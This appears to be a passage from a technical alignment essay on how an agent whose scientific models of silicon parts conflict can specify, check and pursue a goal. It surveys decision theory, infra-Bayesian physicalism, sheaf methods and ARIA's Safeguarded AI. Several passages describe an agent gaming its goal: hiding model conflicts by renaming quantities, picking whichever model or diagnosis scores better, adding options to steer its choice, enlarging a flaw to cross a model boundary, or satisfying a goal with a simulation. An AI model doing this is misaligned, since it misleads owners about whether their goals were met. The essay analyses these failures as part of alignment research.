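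Values in this theory depend on beliefs as well as goals. Suppose the agent learns that small flaws are more common than it thought, so the two probabilities become 0.3 and 0.6. The value of "the part survives" falls to 8, although the owner cares about the same things as before. Specifying only that survival is worth 9 therefore leaves the goal incomplete. The agent also needs to know how the value should change as it learns, so somebody has to give values to more detailed cases.

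### When the probabilities come from different models

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory assumes one probability function over one consistent set of propositions, which contradictory models do not provide. Suppose the continuum model gives a probability of 0.6 for surviving without a flaw and 0.3 for surviving with one, while the atomic model gives 0.3 and 0.6. Both satisfy the formula, but survival is worth 9 in the continuum model and 8 in the atomic one. An agent free to choose its model would report 9, and so would fail the test of no gain from switching. It also cannot combine the continuum model's 0.6 for surviving without a flaw with the atomic model's 0.6 for surviving with one, because they add up to 1.2.

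Contradictory assumptions cause a different difficulty. For someone who knows about atoms, any proposition that treats silicon as infinitely divisible has zero probability. If *X* and *Y* both have zero probability, the formula gives 0/0 and determines no value. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, count the theory's treatment of impossible cases as an advantage. They argue that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about should be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including ones about itself, but should not have to consider cases it regards as impossible. This is sensible for an agent with one set of beliefs, but it means that an agent that knows about atoms can't take the continuum model literally and still get values from it.

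Rewording the propositions can avoid the contradiction. "The average stress in this cubic micrometre is between 99 and 101 megapascals" makes sense whether or not silicon is infinitely divisible, so it can have a positive probability and a value. This is the same approach as stating a goal with a smallest scale and a tolerance. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows such propositions, but it doesn't provide the rewording.

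Quantum mechanics raises the question of whether the propositions have to form one ordinary set. In ordinary logic, "*A* and (*B* or *C*)" is equivalent to "(*A* and *B*) or (*A* and *C*)". This law fails for the propositions of quantum mechanics, where some quantities have no joint values. Bolker observes that expected values still average in the quantum case, and asks whether there is a corresponding logic of decision. *Non-Classical Expected Utility Theory* develops a related idea by replacing the usual structure of events with a more general one that does not have to obey this law. Such a decision theory could help with quantities that cannot be measured together according to a single consistent physical theory. The liquid-drop and shell models are a different problem, because they make incompatible claims about the same nucleus.

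### Demski's answer and Kosoy's objections

Demski treats the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms as optional and prefers a version based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with a series of bets. This version replaces the utility function with an uncertain quantity that the agent keeps estimating.

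This is more suitable for an agent whose models have not yet been reconciled. If the agent valued survival at 9 in one model and 8 in another, and would trade at either price, someone could buy from it at 8 and sell back at 9 for a guaranteed profit. To avoid being exploited, the agent would eventually have to remove the discrepancy. But there is no deadline for doing so, and the agent may have to choose a design tomorrow. The discrepancy is also exploitable only if the agent recognises both propositions as the same. If "survives" in the continuum model and in the atomic model are separate statements with nothing connecting them, no bet can exploit the difference.

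Demski also wants to allow goals that no program could evaluate on a complete world. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through the agent's infinite future will find the press if there is one, but will otherwise search forever. The agent can still use probabilities to choose what to do. If it gives a probability of 1/4 to first pressing the button on day one, 1/8 to day two and so on, that leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected value is 0 at first, −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

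If waiting had some benefit, an agent based on logical induction might wait forever while always believing that it would press the button one day. Demski acknowledges that people might strongly object to this, and considers it an alignment problem to solve.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agrees that goals should not have to refer to the smallest constituents of the world, but objects that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values, and would include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also doubts that we need goals that no program can evaluate. If every day of waiting slightly increased the reward for eventually pressing the button, the agent would have no best plan, because waiting one more day would always be better. In reply, Demski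 proposes aiming for a limit on the agent's mistakes instead.

Working with probabilities doesn't always make such goals manageable either. Kosoy's example starts with a program chosen at random. The button goes down on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps, and never goes down if the program runs forever. Anyone can simulate this process day by day, but no computer can calculate the probability that the button ever goes down.

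Kosoy's objection about the missing language is the more important one for an agent with several scientific models. Most of the difficulty is in matching the propositions in one model to those in another, and the averaging formula applies only after somebody has done that.

### Goals about computations

Kosoy and Alexander Appel published their own proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. Kosoy explains it informally in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In this proposal, the goal refers to computations, which could run in a universe of atoms, fields or anything else.

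Part of the motivation is a problem with agents like AIXI. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel turns black. The agent will take seriously the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. This hypothesis is hardly more complicated than ordinary physics when described in terms of pixels. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because a towel on a camera is a complicated event of no special importance in terms of atoms.

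Kosoy and Appel describe the world from outside the agent. Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, so one may be about particles and another about fields. A hypothesis also includes beliefs about what programs would output and how those outputs are connected to the physical states. Each hypothesis uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges its options by the worst case in the set.

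The "bridge transform" is a mathematical operation that derives from such a hypothesis which programs the universe is running. The universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a faulty screen shows the right digit 90 per cent of the time. If the output were 0, the screen would show 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and if the output were 1, these probabilities would be reversed. The two predictions overlap by 0.1 for each digit, or 0.2 in total, so the universe is running the program with a probability of at least 0.8. If the screen always showed the right digit, the figure would be 1, and if it showed random digits, the agent would have no evidence that the program was running.

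The agent locates itself in the same way. It knows its own program and asks whether the world would look different if that program responded differently to, say, a red room. If so, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately. One hypothesis may be about particles and another about fields, but the results are all about programs. The agent can therefore set the physical states aside, combine the results and apply one goal to them. Kosoy and Appel considered instead giving each hypothesis a translation map to the goal's ontology. They rejected this because the agent would then have to take seriously the idea that a constant of nature doubles when all paperclips are red.

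To state a goal about paperclips, the designers choose a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition. The agent's goal is for the universe to run a simulation of a world with many paperclips, using that model's physics. A universe that contains real paperclips counts as running such a simulation, provided its physics is close enough to the chosen model. The designers still have to choose a description of the world, but it doesn't have to be the true one, and it can stay the same as the agent's understanding of physics improves.

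This handles differences in level of detail well. Kosoy and Appel show that their method behaves consistently when a finer description replaces a coarser one that agrees with it. A hypothesis can also cover only part of the world, so a model could be restricted to its domain of validity. It is less clear how to handle contradictory assumptions. The agent will reject the continuum model as evidence for atoms accumulates, unless someone first weakens it, for example to a claim about average stresses that holds to within 1 per cent.

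The theory is also at an early stage. The 2021 version deals only with finite sets of states and programs, and Kosoy tells Filan that it includes no proof of how well such an agent would learn.

### Programs that an agent cannot want to stop

In the 2021 version, an agent can never prefer that a program not run, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. It follows because any description of the universe might have a finer one beneath it. Even someone with a complete theory of quantum fields couldn't rule out that something smaller was running further programs. The agent assumes the worst about what it can't rule out, so if it wanted a program not to run, it would always assume that the program was running, and no action would make a difference.

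Suppose the owner of a silicon factory wants sound parts and regards cracked ones as worse than nothing:

| Parts that exist | Value to the owner | Value allowed by the principle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One cracked | −5 | At least 0 |
| One sound | 10 | At least 0 |
| One sound and one cracked | 5 | At least as much as one sound part |

The agent can want sound parts, but it can't want to avoid cracked ones. The principle has stranger consequences for goals about people. The destruction of the universe would always be the worst outcome, and creating another universe, disconnected from ours, could never make things worse, even if it contained only suffering.

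Kosoy and Appel suggest that the damage may be limited in practice. An agent would choose wrongly between destruction and a future worse than destruction, but if those are the only options, something has already gone badly wrong. It would also choose wrongly if it had a reason to create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. This could happen if it gave each of two users a separate world, and one user's world contained things the other finds terrible. The flaw seems harder to dismiss for more modest goals. The goal "keep this part from cracking" is to prevent something, and an agent that could only express it as "let there be a sound part" would see no harm in cracked parts as long as a sound one existed.

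An obvious repair is to have the agent assume that no programs are running beyond those it has found. Kosoy and Appel decided against this because the agent's conclusions would no longer stay consistent when it moved to a finer description, and that consistency was one of the theory's main attractions. A non-monotonic version of infra-Bayesian physicalism followed in 2025, so the principle is not essential to the general approach. Some tension is likely to remain, because to act on a wish that a program not run, an agent must be willing to conclude that the program probably isn't running, and a finer description of the physics could later show that it was.

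### Diamonds and forests

Some goals fit this framework easily. "Keep this file uncorrupted" and "find a proof of this theorem" concern information, whatever physical medium carries it. If minds are computations, goals about people's experiences may fit as well. Kosoy and Appel argue that most of what people value concerns people and their interactions, and that our brains contain an implicit theory of both, which could serve as the model for stating the goal.

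Stating a goal about diamond requires choosing how to define diamond. One could use its large-scale physical properties or its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. Kosoy and Appel note that these definitions might agree in our universe but differ in others, and they regard the choice as simply a matter of definition. That is convenient for a thought experiment, but an owner who had never considered the difference might be surprised by what the agent counted as diamond. Kosoy and Appel also leave open how to state the goal if the chosen physics involves chance.

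A simulated diamond counts as much as a real one, since both carry out the same computation. Filan asks whether an agent could prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one, and Kosoy answers that it more or less could not. An agent with a goal about diamond would score the best history that the universe is running, so one simulated world full of diamond would satisfy the goal however little real diamond there was. The simpler the physics in the definition, the less computation that simulation would take. The goal was supposed to avoid the faults of goals about percepts, but as with those goals, the agent could succeed without affecting the real diamond its owner had in mind.

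Kosoy sees some benefit in treating simulations as real, because we would no longer have to worry about whether our own world is a simulation. This position is defensible when the goal concerns people's experiences, but much less attractive when it concerns a silicon part that has to hold a machine together. One could expand the computation in the goal to include the machine and everyone who depends on the part, but a simulation of all of them would still count as a success.

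Forests are harder to define than diamonds, because no accepted model defines a forest exactly. A program would have to describe trees, soil, insects and weather, and someone would have to decide how much each could change before the forest was gone. Kosoy can imagine an agent that values wild nature because "wild nature" is one of the basic concepts in its goal, but writing out that concept would be an enormous task. Even if someone did it, a person may want a particular forest to keep growing on a particular hillside. That person would consider it a complete failure to cut the forest down and run a perfect simulation of it, but a goal about computations can't distinguish the simulation from the real forest.

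## How can an agent detect that its models disagree about the goal?

An agent with no measurement to rely on can still compare its models with each other, but comparing them in pairs can miss a serious conflict.

Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* record whether each of three valves in a factory is open. An agent is considering a plan that will change the valves, and it has three models of the result, each covering only two valves. The first model predicts that *a* and *b* will match, the second that *b* and *c* will match, and the third that *a* and *c* will differ. Each model gives both of its valves an even chance of being open.

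Any two of these models share one valve and give it the same odds of being open. Any two can also be right together. For example, the first two are both right if the valves are all open half the time and all closed the other half. But the three models can't all be right, because if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*, which contradicts the third model.

Now suppose the goal gives one point for each of the three relations that holds. Each model predicts one point for its own relation, which makes three. The actual possibilities are:

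| Position of the valves | *a* = *b* | *b* = *c* | *a* ≠ *c* | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Only *c* different | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Only *a* different | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Only *b* different | no | no | no | 0 |

An agent that added up the predictions would give up 2.5 points to carry out the plan and end up at least half a point worse off.

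*Contextuality beyond the Kochen-Specker theorem* (2016) retells Ernst Specker's parable, an early version of this puzzle. A suitor may open any two of three boxes, and always finds a gem in exactly one of the two. The statements by Aristotle, Plato and Socrates have the same structure as the valves. *Contextuality* (2020) notes that a loop of such statements can have any length, and that leaving out any one makes the rest consistent. With ten models in a loop, an agent could therefore check every group of nine and find no contradiction.

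### When checking pairs is enough

One can draw each quantity as a point and each model as a line between the two points it covers. Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, explain that if the lines form no loops, models that match on what they share always have a joint description. With only the first two valve models, it would be

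*P*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *P*(*a*, *b*) *P*(*b*, *c*) / *P*(*b*).

*Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes this as gluing the probabilities together where they overlap. A theorem by Nikolai Vorob'ev extends the result to models that each cover more than two quantities.

If quantum, atomic and continuum models of silicon each share quantities only with their neighbours, they form a chain, and an agent can detect any disagreement about the goal by checking neighbouring models against each other. If the quantum and continuum models also share a quantity directly, the chain becomes a loop.

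A loop doesn't always produce a conflict. Suppose each valve model gives its relation a probability *p* instead of certainty. At most two of the three relations can hold at once, so their probabilities in any joint description add up to at most 2. The models are therefore compatible only if 3*p* is at most 2, which means *p* is at most ⅔. At *p* = 0.9 they conflict, although no model rules out any position of the valves.

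Such conflicts are common among models chosen at random. Jha and Nechita study how often random pairwise probabilities have a joint description. For three quantities with even odds, four inequalities determine whether one exists. Each inequality excludes a different sixth of the possible choices, so only a third are compatible. Real models should conflict less often than random ones, since they describe the same world.

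The full check takes much more computation as the number of quantities grows. Fifty yes-or-no quantities have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time. An agent can save work by checking only what the goal depends on. If the goal rewarded only *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, the models would predict two points, and opening all the valves would earn two.

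### Gluing descriptions together

Sheaf theory is the mathematics of combining local descriptions into a global one. *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (Abramsky and Brandenburger, 2011) applies it to quantum experiments, in which physicists cannot make all their measurements together. An agent has a similar problem when no single model covers everything in its goal.

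A section is a description of some of the quantities. Restricting a section means dropping quantities from it. For example, restricting the first valve model's description to *b* leaves only the even odds on *b*. Sections are compatible if they give the same result when restricted to the quantities they share. They glue together if a global section, which covers every quantity, restricts to each of them. The valve models' sections are compatible but don't glue together.

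This happens only because the models give probabilities. As Abramsky and Brandenburger point out, definite values that agree wherever they overlap can always be combined into a single assignment. An agent can therefore expose the conflict by assuming that *a* is open. The first two models then imply that *c* is open, and the third implies that it is closed.

To search for a global section directly, the agent gives each of the eight possible positions an unknown probability and solves for the values that reproduce all three models. It must also require that no probability is negative. Otherwise, as Abramsky and Brandenburger prove, compatible sections always have a global section. For the valves, allowing negative probabilities gives a solution in which the first three rows of the table have probability ½ each and the last row has −½. These probabilities sum to one and the expected score is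 three, so a program that only solved the equations would report no conflict.

An agent can also use algebraic tests for obstructions to gluing. If the test in *The Cohomology of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (2011) finds an obstruction, a conflict exists, but the test can miss conflicts.

The mathematics also applies outside quantum physics. *Non-locality, contextuality and valuation algebras* (Abramsky and Carù, 2019) extends it to "a general theory of disagreement" that covers any sources of information one can combine and restrict, including databases and sets of logical statements.

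### How badly do the models disagree?

Scientific models rarely match exactly, so an agent also needs to know how large a mismatch is. Robinson (2016), in *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration*, measures this with the consistency radius. Given a distance between values of each shared quantity, the radius is the largest distance between a shared quantity's recorded value and the value that any description gives for it. If nobody has recorded a shared value, *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces* (2018) uses whichever value makes the radius smallest.

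Suppose two atomic models of a crack in silicon give 400 and 424 broken bonds, and a continuum model gives an area of 46 square nanometres. At eight bonds per square nanometre, the atomic models give areas of 50 and 53 square nanometres. The best shared value is 49.5, halfway between the extremes, so the consistency radius is 3.5 square nanometres. This disagreement is harmless if the owner allows cracks of up to 100 square nanometres, but if the limit is 48, the crack is acceptable according to the continuum model and too large according to both atomic models.

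*Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures* (Dietz and Robinson, 2026) adds weights for the reliability of each source and a test of whether chance could explain the mismatch. It mostly combines the squares of all the mismatches, whereas the earlier version used only the largest mismatch. In simple cases, the method becomes the standard chi-squared test. If each area above has a typical error of 4 square nanometres, chance would produce mismatches this large about 46 per cent of the time. If the typical error is 2 square nanometres, it would do so only about 5 per cent of the time, and the agent should suspect a real conflict.

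The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Models fitted to the same measurements may share an error, so they can agree closely and all be wrong.

Robinson tested the radius on a simulated search for a crashed airliner. The data included a flight plan, radar, two radio direction finders and a satellite image. Robinson calculated the error of a simple estimate of the crash site before and after replacing the data with the nearest fully consistent set.

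| Simulated fault | Consistency radius (km) | Error of simple estimate (km) | Error after combining data (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random errors only | 15.7 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| One direction finder off by 2° | 11.6 | 17.3 | 8.4 |
| The same, plus a wrong velocity | 152 | 193 | 74 |

The large radius in the last case was a useful warning, but a small radius does not show that the data are right. In the second case, the radius fell even though a direction finder was faulty. Robinson could still identify the faulty instrument by looking at the mismatches separately, so an agent should keep the individual mismatches and not just the largest.

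The radius also depends on what the agent compares. If it compares the valve models only on individual valves, the radius is zero. To find the conflict, it has to look for the joint description of all three valves that best fits the models. That description gives each relation a probability of ⅔, whereas each model gives its relation a probability of 1. If distance means the largest difference in the probability of any event, the radius is ⅓.

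Before they have any data, agents can also check whether different routes of translation between the same two models agree. Robinson (2016), in *Sheaf and duality methods for analyzing multi-model systems*, draws a system of models as a diagram with arrows for the translations, and calls it a sheaf only if all such routes give the same result. The translations that rounded a flaw of 2.45 millimetres to 2 directly but to 3 through a middle model would fail this check. In Dietz and Robinson's example, driving from Boston to Providence takes 1.1 hours directly but 1.7 hours through Worcester, so the predicted arrival time is ambiguous until someone specifies the route.

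### Rules for passing conclusions between models

Some models consist of logical statements, and there is no natural way to measure the distance between their conclusions. Multi-context systems suit these models better. They grew out of work by Fausto Giunchiglia, Chiara Ghidini and others on reasoning within separate contexts. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter later gave a general definition. *Symmetry Breaking for Distributed Multi-Context Systems* (2011) sets out that definition.

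Each context has its own knowledge base and its own logic. Bridge rules add statements to one context depending on what other contexts contain or lack. An equilibrium gives each context a set of beliefs that is acceptable under its logic once the applicable bridge rules have taken effect. As in chunk and permeate, only selected conclusions pass between contexts, but this approach also provides a way to identify which transfers cause problems.

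Suppose an agent has a continuum context, an atomic context and a goal context. One bridge rule adds "met" to the goal context if the continuum context contains "the flaw cannot grow". Another adds "not met" if the atomic context contains "bonds are breaking at the tip". The goal context does not accept both verdicts. If both rules apply, the multi-context system has no equilibrium, so it is inconsistent by definition.

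*Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management* (2011) describes two ways to analyse the inconsistency. An explanation identifies the rules that cause it, in this case the two rules together. A diagnosis identifies changes to the rules that would remove it, such as switching off either one.

Sometimes it also helps to apply a rule unconditionally. Suppose one rule marks a region as trusted in the continuum context unless the atomic context contains a problem report for it. A second rule adds that report whenever the region is trusted, because then nobody is checking the details. Trusting the region therefore produces a report that removes the trust, and without the trust there is no report, so the region should be trusted again. Applying the second rule unconditionally, so that it always reports a problem, breaks the circle and leaves the region untrusted. *Contextual and Possibilistic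 Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) describes most repair methods as a combination of these changes, with some rules switched off and others always applied.

A diagnosis restores consistency, but the result may still be false. Even if the part is cracking, switching off the rule that reports breaking bonds is as valid a diagnosis as switching off the other rule. An agent that could choose whichever diagnosis scored better would fail the test of no gain from switching. Eiter and Antonius Weinzierl have proposed choosing between diagnoses using preferences, which someone has to supply.

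### Acting before or after summarising

Models that match on everything observed so far may still predict different effects for an action. Causal abstraction compares their predictions about actions. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) explains the usual requirement that acting in the detailed model and then summarising the result should be equivalent to summarising first and then taking the corresponding action in the coarser model.

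Suppose that in a detailed model, a part loses 3 units of strength for each broken bond at its surface and 1 unit for each broken bond inside. A coarser model includes only the total number of broken bonds. In every part engineers have tested, half the broken bonds were at the surface, so the coarser model fits the data perfectly with a loss of 2 units per broken bond.

The agent now considers repairing ten bonds. If it summarises first, the coarser model predicts a gain of 20 units. If it acts in the detailed model first, that model predicts a gain of 30 units for surface bonds and 10 for interior ones. The models therefore disagree about the action, although they agree about every part that anyone has tested. If interior bonds are easier to repair, an agent using the coarser model would repair those and expect twice the actual benefit.

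De Blanc's search for a translation map rewarded a similar agreement, but it summed the errors over all actions. An agent looking for conflicts should separately check each action it is likely to take.

D'Acunto and colleagues combine causal abstraction with sheaf theory. Their networks contain causal models at different levels of detail, with a linear summary linking each detailed model to a coarser one. A global section gives every model a probability distribution so that all the links hold. They also require that going from a coarser model to a detailed one and back recovers the original exactly.

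This requirement provides a quick test for normally distributed quantities. If a detailed model has three independent variables with variances of 1, 2 and 5, any single variable that summarises them in the required way must have a variance between 1 and 5. If the coarser model's variable has a variance of 7, it cannot be such a summary. A variance within the range doesn't prove that it is one, because the variable might describe something else.

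D'Acunto and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on a five-agent trading system. They built the system's network from real returns on industry portfolios at two levels of aggregation, and the method recovered the links with high precision. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) treats the simpler case in which every model is Gaussian, with each link learned separately.

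In these tests, a consistent network existed and the task was to find it, but an agent with conflicting scientific models doesn't know whether one exists. The method also needs no data from interventions, which makes it easier to use but also risky. As the broken bonds show, a summary can fit all the passive observations and still fail when the agent acts.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that funds mathematical tools for checking what AI systems produce. The programme thesis (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, revised May 2026) describes the aim of finding a "meta-ontology", a common foundation for expressing and combining models written in different languages, such as differential equations and models of random processes. It would also have to represent specifications, which state what behaviour is acceptable, and certificates,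 which are evidence that a system meets those specifications.

The foundation is meant to come from category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, which is closely related to sheaf theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a project called Double Categorical Systems Theory, led by David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK. According to ARIA's *funded projects* list, the programme also supports Kosoy's research. Ammann's further reading includes CatColab, software from the Topos Institute for building models that can work together.

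The thesis describes what the programme intends to deliver before it ends in late 2027, not a finished tool for detecting conflicts between scientific models. Ammann suggests that in fields such as climate science and epidemiology, it may be necessary to check models for consistency instead of correctness. This is realistic where nobody knows the correct model. A common language would make it easier to write down how two models are related, once someone has worked that out.

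### Conflicts in quantities that nobody has matched

All these methods can find conflicts only in quantities that someone has already identified as shared. In Abramsky and Carù's theory, each piece of information is labeled with the variables it concerns. Suppose the third valve model calls its second valve *d* instead of *c*, and nobody notices that *c* and *d* are the same valve. The models then no longer form a loop, and they have a joint description in which *a*, *b* and *c* match and *d* differs. The predicted score is still three points, and no check finds a conflict. An agent that could rename its quantities could hide any conflict this way.

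The opposite mistake is to treat different things as the same. Robinson describes an airline with one table of passengers' flights and another of their frequent-flier miles. If both contain a "Bob", joining the tables produces a single passenger with those flights and miles, although there may be two Bobs. The result looks consistent because the tables had only names in common. An agent could make the same mistake with "temperature" if it compares a value for a few picoseconds at a crack tip with a value for an hour in the whole part.

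Even when two models clearly describe the same thing, someone has to choose what to compare. Dietz and Robinson discuss two eyes looking at a sphere. Because the eyes are in different places, their images of the sphere never match exactly, and comparing the images would produce a false alarm every time. Estimates of the sphere's position made from each image can agree.

The agent can require every model to classify the same outcome as "met", "not met" or "undecided" for the goal, then compare the answers, even if the models have nothing else in common. This is easy for the two chemists who count the bonds in biphenyl differently, because they can start from the same electron density. It is much harder for a quantum simulation that covers six picoseconds and a continuum simulation that covers ten years, because someone first has to establish which states of the two models describe the same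 outcome.

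## What should an agent do when its models disagree about the goal?

An agent that finds a conflict between its models must still choose a plan, often before anyone can resolve the conflict. Suppose it must replace a silicon part with design A or design B, and the owner wants whichever resists damage better. Model 1, a continuum model, scores each design by how many more newtons of load it can carry than the present part. Model 2, an atomic model, scores each design by how many more bonds survive a standard shock than in the present part, in thousands.

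| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10 | 0 |
| Design B | 4 | 5 |

### Three rules and a change of unit

The simplest rule is to average the scores with equal weights. A gets 5 and B gets 4.5, so the agent chooses A. A more cautious agent would compare the designs' worst scores, which are 0 for A and 4 for B, and choose B.

Minimax regret compares what the agent could lose by following the wrong model. If model 1 is the better guide, B yields 6 fewer points than A. If model 2 is the better guide, A yields 5 fewer points than B. The largest regret is therefore 5 for A and 6 for B, so the agent chooses A.

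Now suppose somebody counts bonds in units of five hundred instead of a thousand. Model 2's scores double, to 0 and 10, although the silicon hasn't changed.

| Rule | Choice with the original scores | Choice with model 2's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A (5 against 4.5) | B (7 against 5) |
| Smallest maximum regret | A (5 against 6) | B (6 against 10) |
| Best worst case | B (4 against 0) | B (4 against 0) |

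With two designs and equal weights, averaging and minimax regret always choose the same design, because both compare A's lead in model 1 with B's lead in model 2. Here, multiplying model 2's scores by more than 1.2 switches both choices from A to B.

The worst-case rule gives the same answer both times only because twice zero is zero. Its answer depends on where each scale starts. If model 2 compared both designs with an older part, in which 7,000 fewer bonds survive, its scores would be 7 and 12. The worst scores would then be 7 for A and 4 for B, and the rule would choose A. Such a shift doesn't affect the choice under averaging or minimax regret, because it adds the same amount to both designs' scores.

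Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the agent will reject can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose the agent adds a design C, which scores −4 in model 1 and 9 in model 2. All three rules reject C, but it raises the best available score in model 2 from 5 to 9. A's largest regret therefore rises to 9 while B's stays at 6, so the agent switches from A to B. An agent that draws up its own list of options could steer its choice this way.

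### Where would a common unit come from?

If both models predicted how many years a design would last, their scores would share a unit, and rescaling one model's scores would mean rescaling the other's. Newtons and bonds share no unit, and utility theory doesn't provide one. Multiplying every number in a utility function by two, or adding seven to each, doesn't change how the function ranks plans and gambles. This is harmless for a single utility function. But if each model has its own utility function, each also has its own arbitrary unit, and the average depends on how the units compare.

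The owner can supply the missing comparison. A carries 6 newtons more than B, and B keeps 5,000 more bonds than A, so averaging should favour A only if a thousand bonds matter less to the owner than 1.2 newtons. Few owners would have an opinion about that, but they might know how much they value a year of service. An engineer could estimate how many years each newton and each thousand bonds would add. Tests could show whether those estimates were wrong, but not whether five hundred was the wrong number of bonds to count as one unit.

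Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem. One theory might value total happiness, while another forbids breaking promises. Neither theory determines how much happiness would outweigh one broken promise. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose rescaling such theories so that their scores have equal variance across the options. This prevents a theory from having more influence merely because its numbers are larger.

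For the two silicon designs, this method always produces a tie, because it makes A's lead in one model equal to B's lead in the other. With more designs it can produce a winner, but which one depends on the designs included. Giving the models equal influence may also be a mistake. If the shock breaks millions of bonds in either design, a difference of 5,000 may be trivial, but rescaling would make it look as important as a large difference in load.

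The scientific problem seems easier than the moral one. Nobody can compare moral theories from a standpoint outside all of them. With the models of silicon, however, the owner has reasons for wanting the part, and those reasons often concern something both models have implications for.

### Paying to return to the same design

An agent might avoid fixed rules and use whichever model seems to suit the question. Suppose it has chosen design A, and a supplier offers to replace it with design B for a small fee, describing the offer in terms of bonds. The agent consults the atomic model, finds that B is 5 points better and pays. Another supplier then offers to replace B with A, also for a fee, and describes the offer in terms of loads. The agent consults the continuum model, finds that A is 6 points better and pays again. It now has its original design and has lost two fees.

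This can happen without anyone trying to exploit the agent. An automated design process might use a continuum model at one stage and an atomic model at the next, and revise the same part back and forth, paying for computing and new tooling each time.

A fixed exchange rate between the models prevents such losses, even if the rate is arbitrary. Each design then has one overall score, and the agent pays to swap designs only if the score rises by more than the fee, so a series of swaps can never return it to the design it started with.

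The agent could also accept an exchange only if it is an improvement in every model after the fee. Refusing only the exchanges that are a loss in every model is not enough. Suppose design A′ scores 9 in model 1 and −1 in model 2, one point less than A in each. The agent could exchange A for B, because B scores higher in model 2, and then B for A′, because A′ scores higher in model 1. It would end up with a design that scores lower than A in both models.

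### Restricting the models, waiting for agreement and asking people

Many conflicts disappear if the agent uses each model only in its domain of validity. It would use the atomic model for a missing atom and the continuum model for a part one centimetre across. Someone has to mark out these domains in advance, which is easiest when the models come with reliable error bars. The agent will have no verdict on a situation outside every domain, and may still have conflicting verdicts where domains overlap. If A's main risk lies in one model's domain and B's in the other's, the agent needs a common unit to compare the two risks.

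A fixed boundary between domains can create a bad incentive. Suppose an agent uses the atomic model to assess flaws smaller than one micrometre and the continuum model to assess larger ones. If the continuum model is more lenient, the agent might have to reject a part with a flaw of 0.9 micrometres but could accept it with a flaw of 1.1. It could then improve its score by making the flaw bigger. One remedy is to apply the stricter of the two results throughout a band around the boundary, wide enough that both models give the same result at its edges. The agent would then reject some good parts.

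Another policy is to act only when all the models agree. B scores higher than the present part under both models, so the agent could adopt B. It could not then move to A, because A scores lower than B under model 2. Likewise, an agent that already had A could not move to B, because B scores lower than A under model 1. The result therefore depends on which design somebody proposed first.

Agreement also becomes rarer as the number of models grows. If ten models each have an independent 90 per cent chance of approving a good plan, all ten will approve it only 35 per cent of the time. An agent that needs all ten to approve would therefore reject most good plans, and doing nothing may be dangerous too. If the current part is cracking, every model may rate inaction as the worst option even though they disagree about which option is best.

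When the models disagree, the agent can ask a person. Suppose the owner has agreed that the original scores are comparable, and each model is equally likely to be the better guide. If the agent chooses A immediately, it scores 5 on average. If an expert can identify the better model, the agent will choose A half the time and score 10, and B the other half and score 5, averaging 7.5. Asking therefore adds at most 2.5 points on average, and the agent should not ask if the delay would lower its score by more than that.

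Deferring to people works best if they settle general matters in advance, such as what counts as damage and how to trade one kind against another. An owner can decide whether scratches matter, but may be no better than the agent at judging whether a quantum calculation is accurate. An agent that screens thousands of designs could also raise more questions than anyone can consider properly. How it frames a question could influence the answer too, since the same owner may choose differently when asked about bonds than when asked about loads.

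### Leaving "model-land"

These rules all assume that at least one of the models is a good guide. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) warns against relying on that assumption. Its "model-land" is an imaginary world in which people judge simulations against other simulations and treat an event's frequency in a simulation as its real probability. The paper recommends distinguishing every real quantity from the model quantity with the same name. For example, mountains in climate models can be kilometres lower than the real ones. An agent that had to preserve the snow on a summit might find that its model contained no ground that high.

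Thompson and Smith also doubt that averaging several imperfect models gives a meaningful probability. Researchers who are unsure about the starting conditions can run one model from many starting points and treat the spread of results as a probability distribution, but only if the model's equations are right. They could have used endlessly many other equations, and it isn't clear how to assign probabilities to them all.

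In a chaotic system, a small error in the equations can eventually make a forecast badly wrong, which Thompson and Smith call the Hawkmoth Effect. Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg have questioned how common this effect is, and it should matter little for a silicon part under a steady load. But assigning probabilities to models is difficult even without chaos.

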